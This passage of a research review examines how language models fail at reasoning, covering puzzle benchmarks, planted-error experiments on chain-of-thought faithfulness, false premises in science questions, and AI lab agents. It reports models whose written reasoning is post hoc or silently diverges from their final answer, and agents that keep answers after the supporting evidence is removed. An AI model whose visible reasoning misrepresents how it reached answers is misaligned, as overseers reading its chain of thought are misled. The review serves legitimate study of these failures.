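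The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the full list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40. If the model had only cut its answer short, its moves would have been correct up to where it stopped.

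A small, constant error rate per move does not explain why the first error in the larger puzzles came near move 40. If the rate were high enough to make that typical, a model would complete only about half of the 31-move puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. The error rate per move must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzles. Random token choice does not explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1 failed slightly sooner at temperature zero, which removes that randomness.

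Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Restarting from the middle of a puzzle may be harder than continuing a list, but the result is further evidence that answer length was not the only cause of failure.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, had a more serious flaw. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the original test had scored models as failing these cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but maintain that their conclusion stands because the models already failed with three pairs,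 which takes only 11 crossings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It easily handled two-person boats, and with a four-person boat it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. A 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings if one pair ferries the others over, one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, a setup that has no such routine to repeat. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

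Both sides found evidence that models can have a correct method and still not carry it out reliably. The models Lawsen tested could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi, and those Shojaee and colleagues tested failed even when given the procedure. Sinha and colleagues call this a failure of execution rather than reasoning, whereas Shojaee and colleagues consider following a procedure to be part of reasoning. The disagreement matters little to someone who needs a correct derivation, but the findings suggest having the model write a program where the problem allows it.

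### Where do failures begin?

Software could check every move in the puzzles. Steps in ordinary solutions need a judge, and recent studies usually use another language model.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined a small 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each paragraph was valid, with human checks. More than 85% of the points where a valid solution turned invalid came in the first 30% of the text, and 43.5% of the failed solutions contained only one invalid paragraph. After the error, the model usually continued at length with steps that were consistent with the mistake.

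Measuring an error's position as a share of the full text exaggerates how early it occurred when the model's mistake makes the solution longer. Suppose a model makes a mistake in paragraph 20 of a solution that would have taken 40 paragraphs. The mistake comes halfway through, but if the model then continues to paragraph 100 in search of an answer, the mistake counts as occurring in the first 20% of the text.

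Counting steps from the start avoids this difficulty. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) did this for 14 models on mathematics problems and found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. If every step had the same error rate, first errors would be most common at step 1, because a first error at any later step requires all the previous steps to be right. The peak therefore suggests that steps 3 to 5 are more prone to error than the earlier ones, perhaps because the solver commits to an approach there.

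Judges can also put the error in the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may come well after its cause. For example, a model that wrongly used the cosine in its first line might later check the energy with the correct height and find that the two sides don't match.

### Do failures persist?

Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid paragraph before an error. In just over 20% of the failed solutions, at least one new attempt reached the correct answer, so these failures were avoidable, as they emphasize. In the other nearly 80%, every new attempt failed, even though the model's work up to that point was valid. Many of its errors were therefore more than isolated slips, because the model either couldn't do the next part of the problem or had already chosen an approach it couldn't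 complete.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, draw a similar distinction for larger models between what they call committed failure, where a model settles early on a wrong approach, and persistent uncertainty, where it never settles on any approach. Asking the slope problem repeatedly would expose persistent uncertainty, because the answers might alternate between 17.3 m and 10 m, but not committed failure, because the model might answer 17.3 m every time.

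They tested this idea by measuring how uncertain a model was about each token and using this to predict whether its answer would be wrong. If the first few hundred tokens predicted failure better than the whole text, they counted this as a sign of early commitment. If the prediction kept improving as they included more text, they counted it as persistent uncertainty. The expected patterns appeared in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. The tests covered mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

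The patterns seem real, but their interpretation is less certain. Most measurements were averages or maximums over the text, so adding many routine tokens could hide an early signal even if the model had not committed to anything. The labels also describe a model's results on a whole test, so they can't show that a particular wrong answer came from early commitment.

Frequent backtracking and expressions of uncertainty in a chain of thought are not signs that the model has corrected its errors or checked its answer carefully. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Chains of thought that ended in wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, and more backtracking and expressions of uncertainty around the middle. Hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the errors, so this doesn't show that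 backtracking does harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether early errors do more damage than late ones. In experiments with planted errors, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that early errors carried through to the answer more often, while *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that late errors did more damage on GSM8K. The 2026 paper also found that the difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error.

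### Wrong steps in science problems

In physics, many errors occur before the calculation starts. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PhysElite*, tested 18 models on 11,586 problems from the training materials of physics olympiad contestants, most of which come with diagrams. Three language models divided each solution into steps and graded every step as correct, partly correct or wrong. The table shows the results for three of the models:

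| Model | Average position of first faulty step | Correct answers | Average step score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.48 | 28.1% | 49.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.62 | 20.0% | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.57 | 10.4% | 25.0 |

Stronger models generally got further before their first error, but the position of that error is a weak predictor of the final score. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4o made their first errors at almost the same point, yet Kimi solved twice as many problems.

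Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude's wrong answers by hand. About two thirds came from setting up the problem incorrectly, by misunderstanding the physical situation, misapplying a law or misreading the diagram. Algebra errors accounted for 18% and arithmetic errors for 6%. Claude's rate of solutions that were correct until the last step was only 7.8%, yet this was the highest of the models tested. In one case, it took the statement that a rope's tension was zero to mean that the whole system was in free fall, so it missed one of the two correct solutions.

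The step scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how the judges treat inherited errors. In the slope problem with the cosine mistake, a judge who penalizes only the faulty step would give two out of three, while a judge who also penalizes the resulting wrong distance would give one. The answer scores also raise doubts. The best model, Grok 4.2, got only 33.7% right, although physicists who audited other tests found that frontier models had almost mastered textbook-style problems. o3-mini scored 26.2% without the diagrams, while GPT-5.2 scored 24.0% with them. Faulty reference answers or grading might explain some of these results, and could also lead judges to mark correct steps as wrong.

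*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) graded solutions to engineering problems stage by stage and found that scores on neighbouring stages rose and fell together. The paper attributes this partly to errors accumulating from one stage to the next. But models' scores for identifying the type of problem had almost no correlation with their scores for the final answer (r = 0.06). This could be because knowing the type of problem helps little with solving it, or because nearly every model identified the type correctly, which would leave too little variation in the scores to reveal a connection.

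Errors in the set-up are hard to find by checking whether each step follows from the last, because the later steps often do. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The chain of thought gives the launch year as 1992 and correctly subtracts it from 2025, but the telescope was launched in 1990. The paper's diagnostic tool therefore checks factual claims against web sources separately from the logic. It also links each step to the earlier steps it relies on, so users can trace a wrong answer back to the wrong date.

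## Do models notice and repair an error already in the reasoning?

To find out, researchers plant an error in a chain of thought, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the planted error is the cosine mistake in the slope problem, which makes the height 4.33 m instead of 2.5 m, the model can continue in three ways:

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
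| The error propagates | d = 4.33/0.25 | 17.3 m |
| The model corrects the error | The height needs the sine, so h = 2.5 m and d = 2.5/0.25 | 10 m |
| The model ignores the step | The block stops after 10 m | 10 m |

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models use their written steps at all. A 175-billion-parameter model wrote chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain to include a mistake, and the first model then finished the chain. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%,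 was slightly closer to 6%.

Averaged over where the mistake appeared, the model changed its answer roughly 52% of the time on algebra and 7% of the time on easy school science. Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning is post hoc, meaning the model settled on the answer before writing the steps. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this interpretation. The model scored 96% on the science questions with or without a chain of thought, but writing one raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

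The 52% probably includes some run-to-run variation. The model regenerated the rest of each chain by random sampling, and a model that solves fewer than half of the problems would sometimes change its answer even if it restarted from a correct step.

### Five faults in school mathematics

*Fragile Thoughts* applies the method to 13 models, with 100 GSM8K problems for each of its five faults. Each model received the start of a correct solution, in its original form and with the fault, and had to complete it. This table gives the number of problems solved from the original start and from the faulty one:

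| Model | Arithmetic error | Change of units | False claim from "the problem author" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 |

Arithmetic errors planted in the reasoning reduced the two smallest models' accuracy by more than half. In one problem, the planted step was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini halved the 54 without noting the error. Gemini 3 Flash was given a step that read 40 − 7 = 89, labeled it a typo, recalculated 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large also recovered from that error, but without identifying what was wrong.

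GPT-5.2's loss of 7 problems is small but probably real. The model missed only one problem when the start was correct, so it must have either lost 7 problems and gained none or lost 8 and gained one. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.016 in the first case and p = 0.039 in the second. The paper does not mark this loss as significant, but it doesn't mark Llama's loss of 35 problems either, so its significance markers are not a reliable guide to which losses are real.

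Changing units in the working, for example from 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, is not strictly an error because the length of time is the same. The paper reports that these changes remain a challenge for models of every size. But they lowered the eight largest models' scores by an average of about 4 points, much the same as an arithmetic error did. Some of the losses may come from graders rejecting correct answers given in another unit, and the paper advises caution because many of the questions do not specify a unit.

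The other faults lowered accuracy less. Skipped steps reduced it by 2 points on average, and superfluous steps by less than half a point. The test of superfluous steps was easy, however, because it left the correct solution in place. In the paper's example, the padded text even includes the final answer. False claims from the problem author lowered accuracy by 3 points on average, again with the correct equation still in the text. One such claim, 40 + 5 = 4, led the small model Ministral 8B to reinterpret a plan to do 5 more squats each day as one where the daily increase itself grew by 5, although the model never used the false equation.

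### Reasoning models usually recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They interrupted each model's own chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The model then continued eight times from each altered chain. The researchers counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

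By this measure, most of the models were close to perfect in all three subjects. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between the steps.

Some of the planted steps may have been too easy to recover from because they were not wrong. The paper's example of a wrong step comes from a problem about a two-digit number that becomes a three-digit number when a 5 goes in front of it. In that step, the new number is 500 plus the original and also 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem (the original number is 64). Another language model wrote the planted steps, and if many of the others were also correct, the recovery rate would be too high.

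Recovery often made the chain of thought longer. The table shows the average change in length for four of the models:

| Model | Wrong step | Invented fact | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +32% | +66% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +10% | +15% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +16% | +18% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +390% | +392% | +625% | +331% |

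Irrelevant text lengthened the reasoning more than a wrong step did. Phi-4's reasoning chains also grew by about 400% after another model added a correct step, so errors did not cause most of the extra length.

Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change, although it kept the chain's meaning. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The paraphrases removed much of this language, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover. But paraphrasing rewrote everything up to the interruption, while the other changes affected only one step, so the amount of altered text may also matter.

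They tested the role of doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. When the change was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, early in the solution, adding "Wait" raised the share of robust problems by 21 percentage points. After a wrong step, the share rose by less than 1 point. Prompting for doubt helped models return to the problem much more than it helped them correct an error, although they had little room to improve on wrong steps.

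In another experiment, one model continued an altered chain that a different model had begun. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when continuing chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered in only 67% of cases when continuing chains from QwQ-32B, barely above its 65% on its own chains.

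### Why do the two studies differ?

The models' training is probably one reason. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 61 of its 96 correct answers after an arithmetic error. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B was robust on 94% of problems in one of von Recum and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning models also write much longer solutions, which gives them more chances to recover from an error.

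The experiments differ in other ways that would make recovery look easier for the reasoning models. These models continued their own chains on problems they were known to solve, and they could fail three of eight attempts and still count as robust. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the models had one attempt to complete someone else's solution, often with only a step or two left. A request to complete a partial solution may also suggest that the existing part is correct.

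Neither study edits the private chain of thought of a leading commercial model. Most of these experiments use small open-weight models because researchers must be able to edit the chain of thought to plant an error in it. *Fragile Thoughts* can include GPT-5.2 and Claude only because it puts the partial solution in the prompt.

### Harder tasks make the steps matter more

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether the difficulty of a task affects how models respond. The researchers took correct solutions by three small models, altered one step and had the model continue. On school mathematics, they changed a number or an operation. On general exam questions (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), they added a false claim or faulty logic. These are the shares of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

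| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General exam questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Without planted errors, Gemma's accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three tests, so errors propagated more on the tests where it was less accurate. To check whether the kind of error explained this difference, the researchers also changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from the hardest set. Gemma then answered wrongly 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on school mathematics. Moving the false number further from the true one hardly changed either rate.

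The researchers conclude that a model relies on its chain of thought only when a task is too hard to answer without it. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, fits this pattern less well. It was less accurate on school mathematics than on the exam questions, but errors rarely propagated on either.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study lacks a control. Any change to the reasoning, even a harmless one, can lead a model down a different path, and on a hard problem the new path is more likely to end in a wrong answer. Some answers that the study counts as propagated errors may therefore result from the change itself rather than its false content. Inserting a correct sentence of the same length at the same point would show how many.

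Scoring errors also inflate the share of propagated errors on the hardest tasks. Two people checked a random sample and found a share of 24% on those tasks, while the paper's own labels gave 44%. They found 15% on the exam questions and none on school mathematics, so the order of the tests stays the same but the differences are smaller.

The study is less informative about whether models correct errors or ignore them. A language model sorted the successful continuations into these two groups, and the share it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

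Both this study and *Fragile Thoughts* tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems with an error planted in the reasoning. The model gave a wrong answer 12% of the time in this study, but lost 36% of its correct answers in *Fragile Thoughts*. The studies used different reasoning chains and different kinds of arithmetic error, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

### Sound judgement or unused steps?

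A model that answers correctly after an error is planted in its reasoning may have checked the faulty step and rejected it, or it may never have used that step. In the second case, a scientist would learn little from the chain of thought about how the model reached its answer.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a control that helps separate these explanations. Before planting errors, researchers should measure how often the model answers correctly from the question alone. If it does as well without the chain as with it, a correct answer despite a planted error is not evidence that the model noticed the error. The easy science questions used by Lanham and colleagues fail this check, because the model scored 96% with or without the chain.

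Sensitivity to a planted error can be just as misleading. In Garcia's experiments, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B read a complete solution, which ended with a line stating the answer, and then gave its own answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 points with that line present, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed it. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the final steps contain the important reasoning.

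Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always repeated the wrong answer. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 repeated it 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1% of the time. In the slope problem, a model making this mistake would read d = 2.5/0.25 followed by "the answer is 12 m", and report 12 m. A small model that only copies the last line can therefore appear to depend on every step.

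A step can also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable a reasoning model's final answer was after each step. The probability often rose sharply in a single step, well before the end of the chain, and later steps did not change it. Stopping the models at that point shortened their chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An error planted after that point might therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model never noticed it.

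Some models give the correct final answer without correcting the error in their chain of thought. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted simple mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the chains of four small reasoning models. In one case, the mistake led the chain to conclude that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On school mathematics, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in this way in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the mistake within the chain in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it within the chain in 43% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on harder problems.

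Phan and colleagues call the silent repairs hidden self-correction. They hid the question to check whether the models were solving the problem again from it, and many answers were still correct. This makes it unlikely that the models ignored the chain entirely. But the chain still contained the 3 and the 4, so a model could redo the sum while writing its final response. Either way, someone who read only the chain of thought would have expected a wrong answer.

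### Planted errors are easier than real ones

The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that on unaltered school problems, a wrong chain led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all problems, the great majority of which had correct chains. Among problems with a wrong chain, the models recovered in about 5% to 11% of cases, still far below the distilled models' 55% to 78% recovery rate for planted errors.

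The difference is plausible because a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is one the model would seldom make itself, in a problem it can usually solve. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, so it may repeat them on a second look. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues restarted failed solutions just before the first error, nearly 80% failed again on every attempt. The recovery rate for planted errors is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often models repair their own.

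Training for reasoning also helps with natural errors, but not on every task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model recovers, meaning that its answer is right even though its chain contains at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones, though they recovered only 23% of the time on one set of visual puzzles. On a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often.

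*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines whether four small open-weight models notice and fix errors in a chain of reasoning, and identifies noticing as the main difficulty. Adding a statement of low confidence to the chain steered the models away from wrong paths. But fixing errors was also a serious difficulty, since the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when shown where the error was.

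Models seem to contain some information about errors that doesn't affect what they write. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Given one correct and one wrong chain of reasoning, the classifier identified the wrong one 95% of the time. But the models rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones.

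Yuan and colleagues describe this as awareness of errors, but the classifier may partly detect that a problem is hard. The classifier was already right 79% of the time after the first step, when many of the chains that later failed had probably not gone wrong yet. Attempts to use the signal to correct the reasoning failed, as would be expected if it reflects difficulty rather than the location of a mistake.

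### False statements in science questions

*PHRBench* (2026) tests 18 models on 120 questions each in chemistry, biomedicine and physics, and 100 programming problems. It places a false statement before the question rather than in the chain of thought, so the model has to deal with a bad premise instead of an error in its own reasoning. One question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. Its false statement is that branching makes molecules attract each other more strongly and so raises the boiling point, when branching weakens the attraction and lowers the boiling point. For comparison, each question also has a version with a true statement.

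The models answered each version ten times, which averages out much of the run-to-run variation. The researchers also classified whether each response accepted the false statement, avoided it or corrected it:

| Model | Accuracy with true statement | Accuracy with false statement | Accepted | Avoided | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 46.4% | 46% | 43% | 12% |
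| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 20% | 78% | 2% |

Average accuracy across the 18 models was 7.7 points lower with the false statements than with the true ones. The loss was 6.6 points in chemistry, 7.1 in physics and 8.3 in biomedicine. Relative to the models' accuracy with true statements, though, the loss was largest in chemistry, where they solved only 23% of the questions even with a true statement. They lost 29% of their correct answers there, compared with 13% in physics and 15% in biomedicine.

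*PHRBench* describes a "strong-model trap", in which more capable models are more vulnerable to false context. But stronger models also have more correct answers to lose. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest, but both lost about 15% to 16% of their correct answers. Measured as this share, the loss still grew with capability in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Across families, GPT-5.2 lost 27%, while GLM-4-9B, one of the weakest models, lost 31%.

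Some of these losses may reflect help from the true statements. The true statement about alcohols, that branching weakens the attraction between molecules, is a strong hint. The gap between the two versions therefore combines the harm from a false statement with the help from a true one. This could explain why GLM-4-9B lost so much accuracy although it avoided the false statement in 78% of its responses.

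A model could correct the false statement and still answer incorrectly. Qwen3-235B corrected the statement in 39% of its responses, but only 25% of its responses both corrected it and gave the right answer. The labels also depend on what a model writes. GPT-5.2's visible responses averaged 45 tokens, too few to show much reasoning, and it may have rejected some false statements without mentioning them, so its loss of accuracy is better evidence of a weakness than its low rate of correction.

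### Evidence in the laboratory

In scientific work, an error often shows up as an experimental result that doesn't fit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and had to solve laboratory problems, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution, by running real or simulated experiments. Science News describes the study in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

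Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written records (619 records, according to Science News). In 68% of these records, the agent gathered at least one piece of evidence and continued without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. People who checked 25 of the records largely agreed with Claude's labels.

In 26% of the records, an agent revised its idea after evidence refuted it. Science News reports this as the rate at which agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but the figure is a share of all the records, including any in which the first idea was right and nothing contradicted it. It therefore doesn't show how often an agent kept a refuted idea.

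The 68% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison with human scientists. Agents performed best on routine workflows, such as setting up a simulation, but also ignored evidence most often there, in 82% of records. Many results in a routine procedure need no response. On problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence less often, in 60% of records, but performed worse. Ignored evidence is therefore a poor predictor of failure, though it matters more when the answer depends on it.

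Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to planting an error, in which they started agents partway through earlier successful or failed attempts. On one group of routine tasks, just one or two steps from a successful attempt improved the results, and steps from a failed attempt did little harm. On problems such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, steps from a successful attempt helped only when they covered almost all of the work. Hao and colleagues likewise found that models still failed most rewritten Putnam problems when given the opening of an expert's solution.

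*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests more directly whether agents' answers depend on evidence, by changing the data. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the cells and genes in a dataset, altered the answers no more often than a rerun did, with 98% agreement in both cases. The researchers then removed the evidence that supported the correct answer. Claude agents often noticed that it was missing but kept the answer, and still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Even when the data supported a different option, the agents often kept their original answer.

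An agent that already knows a published result may be right to trust it over one odd dataset. But a benchmark can then credit the agent for an analysis that did not affect its answer, and in new research there is no published result to rely on.

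## Why does the form of a problem affect the answer?

An agent that keeps a published answer after researchers have removed the evidence for it is probably relying on what it saw in training. A common explanation for fragile reasoning in general is also familiarity, meaning that a model solves a problem in its usual form because it has seen many like it, and fails when the form is unusual. Other explanations are that the model lacks knowledge, that its procedures work better on some kinds of content than on others, or that particular parts of the network cause the failures. Several of these could be true at once, since an unfamiliar word may also require unfamiliar facts, and any effect must act through some part of the network.

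### Familiar text and familiar answers

In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding procedure was the same. A model trained to predict text is more likely to produce the correct answer when that answer is a common piece of text.

Contamination is the extreme case. Suppose a model can work out 70% of 200 problems and has also memorized the answers to 50 of them. It would have worked out about 35 of those 50 anyway, so memory adds 15 correct answers and raises its score to 77.5%. If the problems are given new numbers, the score falls back to 70%. Memorization had inflated the original score, so the drop can be mistaken for fragility.

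A memorized answer stays correct when only the names in a problem change, so if contamination is the cause, changing the numbers should lower accuracy more. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this in school mathematics, but harder arithmetic could also explain it. It would be stronger evidence of contamination if models gave the old answer to an altered problem, such as 10 m for the 8 m slope, where the correct answer is 16 m. The medical result is evidence against contamination, because swapping drug names lowered models' scores more on the exam whose questions appeared less often in public training data.

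Distractors may do damage because they make the form of a problem unfamiliar. School problems seldom contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model may have learned to use every number in a problem. Rare wording can't explain the damage, because a distractor can be ordinary English, such as a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo.

### Physics with invented laws

Changing the numbers in a physics problem can't fully separate reasoning from recall, because the laws are in the training data. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in worlds with different laws. In one, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the hardest,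 Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, including the temperature of a sealed cup and the radius of an orbit.

The models received 10 to 12 everyday observations, such as a weight on a spring whose swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, and had to infer the rules without using words like "energy" or "friction". Then, in separate sessions, they made their rules more precise, applied them to new situations and reviewed their own work. Each model made five attempts per world.

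| World | Inferred the rules | Passed every required stage | Numerical predictions with the right direction but wrong size |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
| Aristotle | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | few numerical predictions |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 23 of 60 |

In Decay World, the models got the direction of every change right, but 23 of their 60 predictions had the wrong size. Zhang attributes these errors to the models' use of relations from standard physics, most often to their treating energy as the quantity that decays. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would shrink to only about 6 cm in 100 seconds, not to the correct 3.7 cm.

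This is good evidence that a familiar law can displace an unfamiliar one partway through a calculation. But no prediction in the F = mv world showed this switch, even though F = ma is at least as familiar as anything about energy. In that world the mistake came earlier, when Gemini inferred F = ma from the observations in four of its five attempts. Decay World is also harder in other ways. The models failed to infer its full set of rules in 8 of 15 attempts, so some of the wrong predictions may have come from wrong rules.

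Some of the 23 may even be defensible. The rest of ordinary mechanics is supposed to hold in Decay World, including the rule that the height a ball reaches is proportional to the square of its launch speed. Lowering the speed by 1% lowers the height by about 2%, so the two can't both fall by 1% a second. A model that calculates one from the other is applying a law that was meant to remain in force.

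### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

A model may also fail in a new setting because it lacks a fact, even if its reasoning is sound. In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) try to separate failures of knowledge from failures of reasoning, using 144 pairs of short problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The problems in a pair are meant to need the same steps but different knowledge. For example, finding the pressure of a gas and finding the acidity of a solution both require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the values and calculate. The researchers argue that if a model solves only one problem in a pair, it must lack the knowledge needed for the other.

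Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what reasoning adds. In five comparisons, they tested either a reasoning model against an ordinary one or the same model with reasoning switched on and off. In 69 pairs, the reasoning version solved at least one problem that the other version did not. In 63 of these (91.3%), it did so on only one of the two problems. They conclude that on short problems reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts and does not improve its logic.

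The losses make this doubtful. For three of the comparisons, the paper reports both:

| Comparison | Problems gained | Problems lost | Pairs with one gain | Pairs with two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on or off | 21 | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on or off | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| o3-mini against GPT-4o mini | 16 | 87 | 16 | 0 |

Switching reasoning on gained about as many problems as it lost, as one would expect if it had no effect and the answers varied by chance. If the 75 individual gains across the five comparisons had fallen on problems at random, about 97% of the affected pairs would have had only one gain. The observed 91.3% is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion. A pair may also show only one gain because the model had already solved the other problem without reasoning.

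The paired problems are not always well matched. In one physics problem, water flows at 18 m/s through a pipe 2 cm wide, and the solver has to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. This means squaring the widths to compare the areas, which gives 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. The matching chemistry problem, about gas passing through a membrane, relies on the same principle that what flows in must flow out, but it takes one step fewer because the areas are given.

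Another example has a wrong answer in the key. In its chemistry problem, salt solutions have a mean concentration of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.042, and the task is to find the probability that the average of 36 samples lies between 0.836 and 0.859. The standard error is 0.042/6 = 0.007, so the limits are 2 standard errors below the mean and 1.29 above it, which gives a probability of about 0.88. The key lists 0.6247, which is the correct answer to the partner problem. A model that solved both problems would get credit for only one, and this could be counted as a difference in knowledge. Three language models screened the pairs, but the rule for accepting a pair did not depend on whether the answers were right.

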